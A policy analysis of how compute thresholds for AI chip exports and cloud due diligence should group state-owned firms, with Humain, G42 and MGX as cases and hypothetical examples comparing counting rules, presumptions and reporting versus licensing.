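Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), announced Humain's launch in May 2025, describing it as "a PIF-owned company" that would work across the whole AI business, from data centers to models (PIF, 2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both PIF and Humain. HUMAIN's *Our Board of Directors* also lists the ministers of communications and of the economy, PIF's governor, two royal court advisers and the head of the state's data and AI authority.

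Humain would have almost no case for independence from the state under the European Commission's criteria. Government ministers sit on its board, whereas CGN at least shared no directors with SASAC. But state control is little help in deciding whether to group Humain with PIF's other companies. PIF also owns an airline, for example, and the crown prince's control of both companies does not mean the airline uses Humain's chips.

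Aramco, the national oil company, is a more serious candidate for grouping. PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet under which Aramco would buy a "significant minority stake" in Humain while PIF kept the majority. They would combine their AI programmes, and both would contribute AI assets and staff to Humain. The announcement did not give the size of the stake. If the deal goes through as described, any chips that Aramco transfers to Humain will count as Humain's under ordinary corporate rules. Chips that Aramco keeps, such as those in clusters for analysing oil fields, are harder to classify because they could serve either its own business or the joint programme.

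### What the United States approved

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). If each chip counts as one B300, with a TPP of 54,000, each company's allowance is 1.89 billion TPP, equal to about 119,000 H100s or 157 times the US limit for a data center's Chinese customers. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). BIS was to monitor the companies' compliance.

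G42's position changed much more than Humain's in July 2026. A final rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE into a group of close US partners but kept a licence requirement for advanced chips going there, unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. That list contains UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The exception sets no maximum number of chips, so the figure of 35,000 apparently no longer limits G42 while its approval lasts. The rule did nothing for Humain because it does not cover Saudi Arabia.

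The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. According to the rule's preamble, they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. The rule does not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares to American investors. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts said they had never seen such a condition.

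BIS kept the approved-list approach in its November 2026 rule. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the July rule had relied partly on a worldwide licence requirement left over from the abandoned AI diffusion framework. BIS has now replaced that with requirements for particular countries. The one for the UAE exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. G42 is an approved customer under these rules, but it is also a provider under BIS's separate controls on how buyers use chips, so it still has to count what its data centers rent to Chinese companies.

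### Company, country or project

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for one company in each country, so the approvals do not show whether it was counting by company or by country.

The July 2026 rule is more informative because it deals with several parties in the same country. It approves government agencies, but this approval "does not extend to UAE state-owned corporations". MGX is not on the list, although BIS intends to favourably review licence applications that involve it. The rule does not name Mubadala or Khazna. A company that wants to join the list applies for itself, and BIS considers its compliance capabilities and track record.

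BIS also defined G42 more narrowly than its American competitors. Approval of a company such as Microsoft covers its subsidiaries automatically. G42's entry names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has a separate entry, so other companies that G42 controls do not seem to be covered. Khazna could presumably still house chips for an approved tenant, since only the recipient and the end users need approval.

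The politics of the chip exports took place between countries. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, welcomed the exports as a milestone in the partnership "between our two nations". Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the approvals as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy". In July 2026 BIS cited the UAE's help in the US war against Iran. That help has no bearing on whether G42 and MGX share chips.

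The approvals are also connected to the UAE's plan, under a framework agreed in May 2025, to build a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt. But the entries for G42 and Core42 leave the address column blank, so their approval does not seem to depend on which site receives the chips. Legally, each approval therefore applies to a named company, even though two governments negotiated the company's access.

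It would be a mistake to treat the list as a finding that Abu Dhabi's companies are separate customers, because BIS could sensibly approve G42 and MGX separately and still add their chips together if it ever set a limit on Abu Dhabi's total. Naming companies one by one is the cautious way to give permission, since approving G42 does not approve a sister company that nobody has examined. If a regulator limits a quantity, however, counting each company separately is lenient because each gets its own allowance.

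### What grouping would change

With tens of thousands of chips each, G42 and Humain would be far above most proposed thresholds for extra checks on their own, so grouping state-owned enterprises would make little difference to whether they reach one. Grouping would matter more for their smaller affiliates, and for a company such as Core42 that rents a moderate amount of compute from a foreign provider.

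Suppose a cloud provider has four customers from Abu Dhabi. Core42 uses compute equal to 45% of a threshold, Khazna 20%, MGX 25% and the state oil company ADNOC 15%. These figures are invented, but the links between the companies are as reported.

| Counting rule | Companies in the largest group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | Core42 | 45% |
| Majority-owned subsidiaries with their parent | Core42 and Khazna | 65% |
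| Companies with the same chairman, plus subsidiaries | Core42, Khazna and MGX | 90% |
| Companies that share any director, plus subsidiaries | All four | 105% |
| Companies that the government owns by majority | ADNOC | 15% |

The last row assumes that G42 is private and that Mubadala owns no more than half of MGX. A rule for state-owned firms would then apply to the oil company but to none of the AI companies in the example.

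ADNOC belongs in the group of four only because Al Mubarak sits on both its board and G42's. Grouping companies that share a director would also add the bank he chairs, if it were a customer. If the rule also counted senior executives, the provider would have to treat Microsoft, a large American cloud company, as part of an Emirati one, because Microsoft's president is a G42 director. Sharing a single director is too common to establish that two companies are one customer.

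The case for counting MGX with G42 is much stronger, because the two share a chairman and a second director, are reportedly linked by cross-ownership, and have invested jointly in Khazna. If G42 does own exactly half of MGX, whether an ownership rule groups them would depend on its wording. The suspended US Affiliates Rule uses "at least 50%", which would put MGX in both G42's group and Mubadala's. EU merger law requires more than half, so the shareholding alone would not put MGX in either group.

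If a regulator capped each company at 35,000 chips, a second company under the same leadership could apply for another 35,000. This is a practical reason to look closely at Abu Dhabi's companies, although there is no evidence that Abu Dhabi has used MGX to get a second allocation. The risk is easier to check there than in China because Mubadala, MGX, G42, Core42 and Khazna form only 10 possible pairs.

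Even when the right companies are grouped together, their combined total can overstate how much compute they use. Khazna is a wholesale data-center company, so many of the chips in its buildings may belong to tenants. G42 sells "sovereign AI", a service that lets other governments run their own work on its computers, so some of the compute use counted as G42's may be its customers', as with China's telecom operators.

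The condition about becoming an American company would also complicate a rule based on ownership. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to be mostly owned by US investors, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Such a sale would remove G42 from any group defined by majority ownership from Abu Dhabi, but the firms could work together as before if Tahnoon and Al Mubarak stayed on the board and MGX still used the same clusters. If G42 only registered in an American state, its owners and group would stay the same.

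### Funds that do not direct their companies

Sovereign funds also own shares in many companies that they do not run. The UAE is a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM, and these three American developers compete to build the most capable models. A rule that combined the compute of every company with Emirati investment would count all three and G42 as one customer, which would be useless to a provider. Minority investments like these show where a fund expects profits and are very weak evidence of shared compute.

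Majority holdings are harder to judge when the owner says it does not interfere. Singapore's finance minister is the only shareholder of Temasek, a state investment company that owns majorities of Singapore Airlines and the telecom operator Singtel. Temasek's stated policy is to leave business decisions to its companies' boards and managers. If Temasek keeps to this policy, a provider should count the airline and Singtel as separate customers, although the usual parent-and-subsidiary rule would group them.

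Indonesia's competition authority gave such assurances little weight. In 2007 it ruled against Temasek because Singtel and another Temasek company, ST Telemedia, held stakes in the country's two largest mobile operators, although Temasek had said it played no part in running either. The ruling shows that a regulator may discount a declared policy when it thinks common ownership is doing harm. It was about competition between phone networks, however, so it is not evidence that Temasek's companies would share computers.

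Any fund can publish a policy of non-interference, so better evidence would come from cases where following it went against the owner's financial interest. For example, a Temasek company might buy compute from an outside supplier even though a sister company had suitable spare chips at a similar price, or two sister companies might bid against each other for the same cluster. One such purchase could have a technical explanation, but a record of them over several years would be fairly convincing.

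Board papers could also show who proposed the directors, whether the fund had to approve budgets, and whether it had ever asked a company to use a particular supplier. A cloud provider is unlikely to see such papers unless a regulator makes disclosure a condition of counting the companies separately. The provider can see whether two companies have different administrators, pay their own bills, and keep their data and jobs apart on its network. That would be good evidence about the chips it rents to them, but not about any cluster they share elsewhere.

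A fund can be passive towards one company and closely involved in another. Mubadala may leave most of its investments to their managers, but its chief executive helps oversee both G42 and MGX. A general statement about how Mubadala treats its portfolio is therefore a poor reason to count the two as separate customers.

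## Counting rules compared: over-aggregation against evasion

A provider has specific reasons to count the Emirati companies G42 and MGX together, because the same people help lead both. The case for grouping all of a government's firms is more general. It has four premises:

1. The risk that a compute threshold addresses depends on how much computing power one decision-maker can use.
2. A state can direct the firms it owns.
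3. Those firms can pool their compute, or work separately and combine the results.
4. A provider that counts each firm separately will miss such a project if every firm stays below the threshold.

The conclusion is that a provider should count all firms under one government as one customer.

Each premise is true of at least some state-owned firms. But together the premises show only that such firms could act as one customer, and the conclusion is that the provider should count them as if they already do. Whether that is reasonable depends on how easily the firms could pool their compute unnoticed and on what happens to firms the provider groups by mistake.

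### Power to direct and actual use

The obvious objection is that a government can have the power to direct its companies without using it. SASAC could perhaps order State Grid and the salt corporation to train a model together, but that does not mean they are doing so.

A defender of grouping can reply that thresholds are always based on what a customer could do. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for weather forecasting exceeds the US limit even if it never trains a language model. The owner might also give its order after the provider has finished its checks.

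This reply works for a single company, which already holds the chips and can switch them to another task without anyone's help. Two state-owned firms would have to move data between their clusters, or one would have to give the other's engineers access to its cluster. These steps can leave traces in the provider's account records and network logs. The state's power to direct its firms is therefore a good reason for a provider to look for such traces, but a weak reason to add up the firms' compute before it finds any.

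Waiting for proof of a joint project would make little sense if two firms could pool their chips with almost no further steps, for example because the same administrators already run both accounts.

### Whether separate clusters can serve one project

In 2023, pooling chips from different places looked impractical for training the largest models. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department by the two researchers behind the know-your-customer scheme, estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would need at least 48,000 H100s to finish in 60 days. Heim and Egan wrote that frontier developers needed large, interconnected clusters because chips exchange a great deal of data during training. On this view, five firms with a few hundred chips each in different cities could not usefully train one large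 model together.

More recent evidence suggests that distance is less of an obstacle than it was. China Unicom claims to train large models across regions, although the claim covers only its own network. BIS also wrote a rule on linked data centers, which it would have had little reason to do if distant sites could not work together. But the rule's legal definition doesn't show how well training works across distant sites, and it also covers running finished models, for which distance matters less.

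The level of the threshold probably matters more than progress in networking. It takes only 758 H100s to pass the US limit of 12 million TPP. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a customer just above the limit is not training a model on that scale. It might be training a much smaller one or adapting an existing one. A few hundred chips fit easily in one building, so firms that wanted to pool enough compute to pass the limit could rent from the same data center. The objection about scattered clusters is therefore much weaker against grouping firms under the US limit than under a threshold meant for frontier models, where it is strong.

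Firms can also divide up work that needs little communication. Heim and Egan note that copies of a finished model can run in many data centers, with fast connections needed only inside each small group of chips. One firm could use a model to produce training examples for another firm to train on. The two would need to exchange only files, and each would look like an ordinary customer. But companies all over the world train on each other's published datasets and models, so if using another firm's results were enough to make two firms one customer, the group would have no sensible limit. A counting rule should at least require that the firms planned the work together.

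Heim and Egan also raised the possibility that Chinese firms might rent foreign chips for many small tasks to free their chips at home for training. A check for shared projects would not detect this. It is plausible, since China Mobile and China Telecom report using more than 90% of their capacity. But a private games company that moves its work abroad frees domestic chips just as a state shipping line does. The possibility is therefore a reason to monitor how much the whole country rents, and has little to do with who owns the firms.

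### State influence without ownership

Governments can also direct firms they do not own, through licences, contracts or informal pressure. If the power to direct firms is enough to group them, the group should include many private companies too, and the argument no longer supports a rule only for state-owned enterprises.

Defenders of an ownership rule can answer that an owner's powers, such as SASAC's over appointments, are stronger and easier to document. A regulator may also reasonably choose a boundary that providers can look up. But ownership can be a poor guide to who shares compute. A rule for majority state-owned firms might leave out G42 but would include Singapore Airlines. A rule based on joint projects avoids this problem because it applies the same test to private and state-owned firms.

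### Too many firms in the top tier

Due diligence tiers are meant to help providers and officials decide which customers to examine closely. A high threshold can leave very few customers in the top tier. In 2023, Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen organisations were training models at the scale of 10^26 operations.

If a provider counts all of a government's enterprises as one customer, they all enter the top tier as soon as their total passes the threshold. Any enterprise that opens an account later also enters the top tier, even if it rents a single server. Being in the top tier then shows only that a customer is state-owned, which the provider already knew when it formed the group.

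The provider could deal with this by grading its checks within the group, with full checks for large users and a short form for the rest. That would work, but how closely the provider checked each firm would then depend on that firm's own use. The provider could do the same without grouping the firms, by setting a lower trigger for individual state-owned customers, much as the EU's bank guidelines do for large borrowers.

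### Accounts with other providers

If a government's firms split their purchases among several providers, each provider can follow the whole-state rule and still count a total below the threshold.

Heim and Egan suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures from US providers every six months on how much compute they supply to each region. Companies would report only to the government, which would reduce the antitrust problem of competitors sharing data. Regional totals would show a sudden rise in Chinese use, but not which firms were responsible. A 60-day training run could also start and finish between two reports.

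If providers reported individual customers more often, officials could add up the compute used by any combination of state-owned firms across the whole market. Providers would not have to agree in advance on which firms belong together. The fact that providers can't easily see each other's accounts is therefore a better argument for central reporting than for having each provider count more firms as one customer.

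### Eight firms and a threshold of 12 million TPP

In a hypothetical example, eight firms owned by one government rent advanced chips from one foreign data center. Four telecom firms rent 3.5 million TPP each (about 221 H100s), three energy firms rent 1.5 million each, and a chemical firm rents 0.5 million, for a total of 19 million. These figures include each firm's subsidiaries. The example uses the US threshold of 12 million TPP.

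Three of the telecom firms and two of the energy firms are using all their rented chips to train one model. Their project uses 13.5 million TPP. The other three firms work alone.

| Counting rule | Largest total | Firms over the threshold | Project members missed | Uninvolved firms included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm by firm | 3.5 million | None | 5 | 0 |
| By sector | 14 million | 4 telecom | 2 | 1 |
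| Whole state | 19 million | All 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Joint use, if the provider finds the project | 13.5 million | 3 telecom, 2 energy | 0 | 0 |
| Presumed together, before any firm responds | 19 million | All 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Presumed separate, before anyone finds a link | 3.5 million | None | 5 | 0 |

If there were no joint project, the sector rule would wrongly include four firms and the whole-state rule eight. Counting firm by firm or by joint use would not wrongly include any.

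The table makes joint use look better than it is, because it assumes that the provider has identified the project. In practice, the provider has to obtain that information, and the rules differ in who must supply it.

### Counting firm by firm

Under this rule, a firm has to prove its identity and disclose its subsidiaries, but nobody has to prove anything about the firm's relationship with the state. The provider can check most of this information in company registers, and the firm can work out how the rule applies to it before signing a contract.

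The firms in the example would attract little attention. The largest is at 29% of the threshold, well below the 50% warning level that Egan and Heim proposed. A sales team might not notice them either. Egan and Heim report that in 2023, customers usually had to negotiate with the provider only if they wanted more than 512 AI chips. Each of these firms has fewer than half that many.

A regulator could reduce the gap by also counting chips that one firm rents on another's behalf, as BIS does when it covers compute supplied "to or for" a company. But the provider would then have to ask whom each customer is working for, which makes the rule partly a joint-use rule.

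### Counting the whole state

The whole-state rule also requires little proof, since the provider needs to show only that the same government owns the firms. It is the hardest rule to avoid by reorganising firms, because setting up another state-owned company would not create a new allowance at the same provider.

Counting state firms as one customer is less simple than it looks, because a regulator would still have to decide whether "the state" includes provincial and city firms, and how to treat minority stakes. Once it has decided, a firm covered by the rule cannot get an exemption by proving that it works alone. The chemical firm in the example uses 4% of the threshold but faces the same checks as the telecom firms.

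Operators would probably reorganise their data centers in response. Under the US rule, Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute for Chinese and other restricted customers from the compute for everyone else. That would protect other customers from delays, but it could also put a government's firms in the same facility, where they could most easily pool their chips. The operator would, however, see the connections between those firms more easily.

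### Counting by sector

A sector rule, like the one the European Commission applied to Chinese energy firms in the CGN case, requires proof of common ownership and of each firm's industry. A provider can usually look up a firm's main business, but many state-owned groups operate in several industries.

The result can depend on how the regulator defines sectors, even though the firms' use of compute stays the same. If it treated telecoms and energy as one sector because both run national networks, the total would be 18.5 million and seven firms would be over the threshold. If it instead separated mobile from fixed-line telecoms, with two firms in each, neither pair would exceed 7 million and no firm would be over the threshold.

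Grouping firms by industry makes some sense because firms in one industry have similar needs and may answer to the same officials. But they are often rivals, and firms from different industries may have more to offer each other in an AI project, for example if one has chips and the other has useful data. Firms that knew the rule could also evade it by choosing partners from outside their industry.

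In the example, the sector rule misses the two energy firms in the project and includes a telecom firm that is not part of it. It is the only rule in the table that makes both kinds of error.

### Counting by joint use

Under a joint-use rule, the provider adds up the compute of firms that work on the same model, share a cluster or rent chips for one another. The provider has to look for signs of a joint project, and the regulator has to prove one if the firms dispute it.

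An AI chip usually serves only one customer at a time, so a provider knows who is using which chips. It also knows how the chips are connected. Heim and Egan listed signs that could help it distinguish training from running a finished model. Training keeps most of the traffic inside the cluster, while a model in public use sends a steady stream of data to many outside addresses. These signs would not reveal whose project it was, but the provider could look into that by checking whether data was passing between two customers' training clusters, or whether the same engineers had access to both.

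A telecom company and a power company exchange data for ordinary business reasons, so traffic between them proves very little about whether they are one customer. Some providers have also designed "confidential computing" services so that they cannot see what their customers run. A provider can ask customers what they are doing, but Heim and Egan concede that the answers are hard to verify.

Contracts can help with this. Katten advises operators to get statements from customers about how they will use the compute, including for model training. It also recommends banning resale to restricted customers and backing the ban with rights to audit customers and suspend their service. With similar terms on joint projects, a provider could suspend a firm for giving a false answer without first proving to a regulator that the project existed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that older contracts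 may not give operators the information or protection they need.

Providers might prefer not to find out that customers are working on a joint project, since they earn money from each of them. US export rules partly address this by defining "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly likely. AnJie Broad warns companies that they cannot claim ignorance by not looking, asking or keeping records. A joint-use rule with the same standard would require a provider to act on strong signs of joint use, even without certainty.

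The regulator also has to say how much of each member's compute to count. If the five firms used only half of their chips for the project, it would use 6.75 million TPP, which is below the threshold, although the firms would still rent 13.5 million between them. Counting only the project's share is more accurate, but it gives members a reason to understate that share. A fair compromise would be to count all of a member's compute unless the member can show what the rest is used for.

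None of this works if the five firms rent from five providers that do not share information, though the government may know more than the providers do. WilmerHale explains that under the November 2026 rule, BIS can notify individual companies that they need a licence to supply specified items to certain persons or destinations. If officials learned of a joint project through intelligence, they could presumably use such notices to stop supplies to its members without waiting for a provider to notice the connection.

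### Presuming that firms are together, or that they are separate

A rebuttable presumption gives the provider a starting point and decides who loses if the evidence is missing. It can run in either direction.

If the rule presumes that state-owned firms are one customer, all eight firms start in one group, and each has to prove that it does not belong there. Whether any can leave depends on what they have to prove. In US anti-dumping law, a majority state-owned exporter cannot show that it is independent of the state. Under that test, all eight firms would stay in the group, so the presumption would give the same result as the whole-state rule but require more paperwork.

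A test of shared use would give the uninvolved firms a real chance to be excluded from the group. The chemical firm could show who has access to its 32 or so chips and what they run, and could agree to an audit. It knows these facts much better than it knows what its owner has discussed with other firms. If all three uninvolved firms passed the test, the group would shrink to the five project members and 13.5 million TPP, which is the correct count.

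But one mistaken exemption could then keep the group's total from exceeding the US limit of 12 million TPP. If a telecom firm in the project also persuaded the provider that it worked alone, the remaining four members would have 10 million TPP. If an energy firm did so instead, the total would be exactly 12 million, which is still not above the limit. The provider would be less exposed to this mistake if the uninvolved firms had never replied, because they would still be counted and the total without the telecom firm would be 15.5 million. Whether the provider checks the project would therefore depend on how promptly unrelated firms filled in their forms.

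If the rule presumes that firms are separate, the provider starts with eight customers and needs specific evidence to combine any of them. It can limit its search to the larger ones. With a trigger at 20% of the threshold, the same ratio as in the EU's bank guidelines, it would question the four telecom firms but not the energy or chemical firms. If it asked each telecom firm who else was involved in its projects, truthful answers would also reveal the two energy firms, although they are below the trigger. If it asked only whether the telecom firms were working with each other, it would count 10.5 million TPP and wrongly conclude that the project was below the threshold.

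This presumption relies heavily on honest answers. A regulator could strengthen it by requiring firms to explain any specific sign of a link between them that the provider finds, such as shared administrators. If they refused, the provider would count them together, since refusing to answer a specific question is better evidence against a firm than having a state owner. BIS already takes a similar approach to data centers that withhold information from chip sellers.

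The choice of presumption matters only when evidence is missing or mixed. If the provider had a complete and accurate account of what the firms were doing, it would identify the same group of five under either presumption.

### A report or a licence

The best counting rule also depends on what happens to a firm that crosses the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, includes both licence and reporting requirements. It exempts American recipients from the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries only if the exporter files reports. According to the National Law Review, these reports are due monthly and must identify the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the number of chips and their TPP.

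BIS does not use such reports to count what state-owned firms rent, but the format would suit that purpose. A report can list eight firms and their common owner without settling whether they are one customer. Officials can add up the figures in several ways and change the grouping later. A licence rule has to settle that question in advance, because someone has to know whether the firms can have the chips.

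Applied to the eight firms, the two consequences work out as follows:

| Counting rule | If crossing the threshold means a report | If it means a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Firm by firm | Officials receive nothing | The project goes ahead without a licence |
| By sector | Four reports, without the two energy firms in the project | An uninvolved telecom firm has to wait, while two project members do not |
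| Whole state | Eight reports, including all five project members | Three uninvolved firms have to wait |
| Joint use | Five reports, but only after the provider has found the project | Only the project members have to wait, if the provider finds them |

The choice of rule depends on how much harm a missed project would do, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the eight firms include a joint project like this one. The whole-state rule wrongly includes eight firms if there is no project and three if there is, for an average of 7.95. Counting firm by firm wrongly includes none, but it misses a project 1% of the time. The whole-state rule is better if missing a project does more than 795 times as much harm as wrongly including one firm (7.95 divided by 0.01).

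If wrongly including a firm creates an hour of paperwork, doing so for 795 firms creates about 20 weeks of work for one person. A regulator worried about dangerous AI models would surely accept that. If each firm instead goes a month without the chips it needs, the delays add up to more than 66 years. A regulator might still accept this to reduce a catastrophic risk, but it would need much better reasons.

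The 1% is invented, and the calculation favours reporting because it assumes that officials would recognise the project in the files. If they recognised only one project in four, the break-even point would rise to 3,180 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work, which is still a modest amount of work. But a report is useful only if someone can act on it before the training ends.

Heim and Egan wanted the government to monitor how much compute each region used, but to deny above-threshold compute only to named organisations, such as those on the Entity List. They opposed restricting whole countries at that stage, partly because customers might move to less regulated providers. BIS has since gone further, with a licence requirement based on headquarters.

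A broad licence rule makes more sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot freely buy, which fits the purpose BIS gave in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Counting unrelated firms together is then less of a mistake, because the policy targets each of them. But the combined total is a poor guide to who is training a powerful model.

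Regulators can also use a report to decide who needs a licence. In the example, officials might see that five firms from two industries all rented more servers in the same data center in the same month. They could ask those firms what they were doing and require a licence only if the answers, or a refusal to answer, suggested a shared project. The chemical firm would have appeared in the report but kept its servers.
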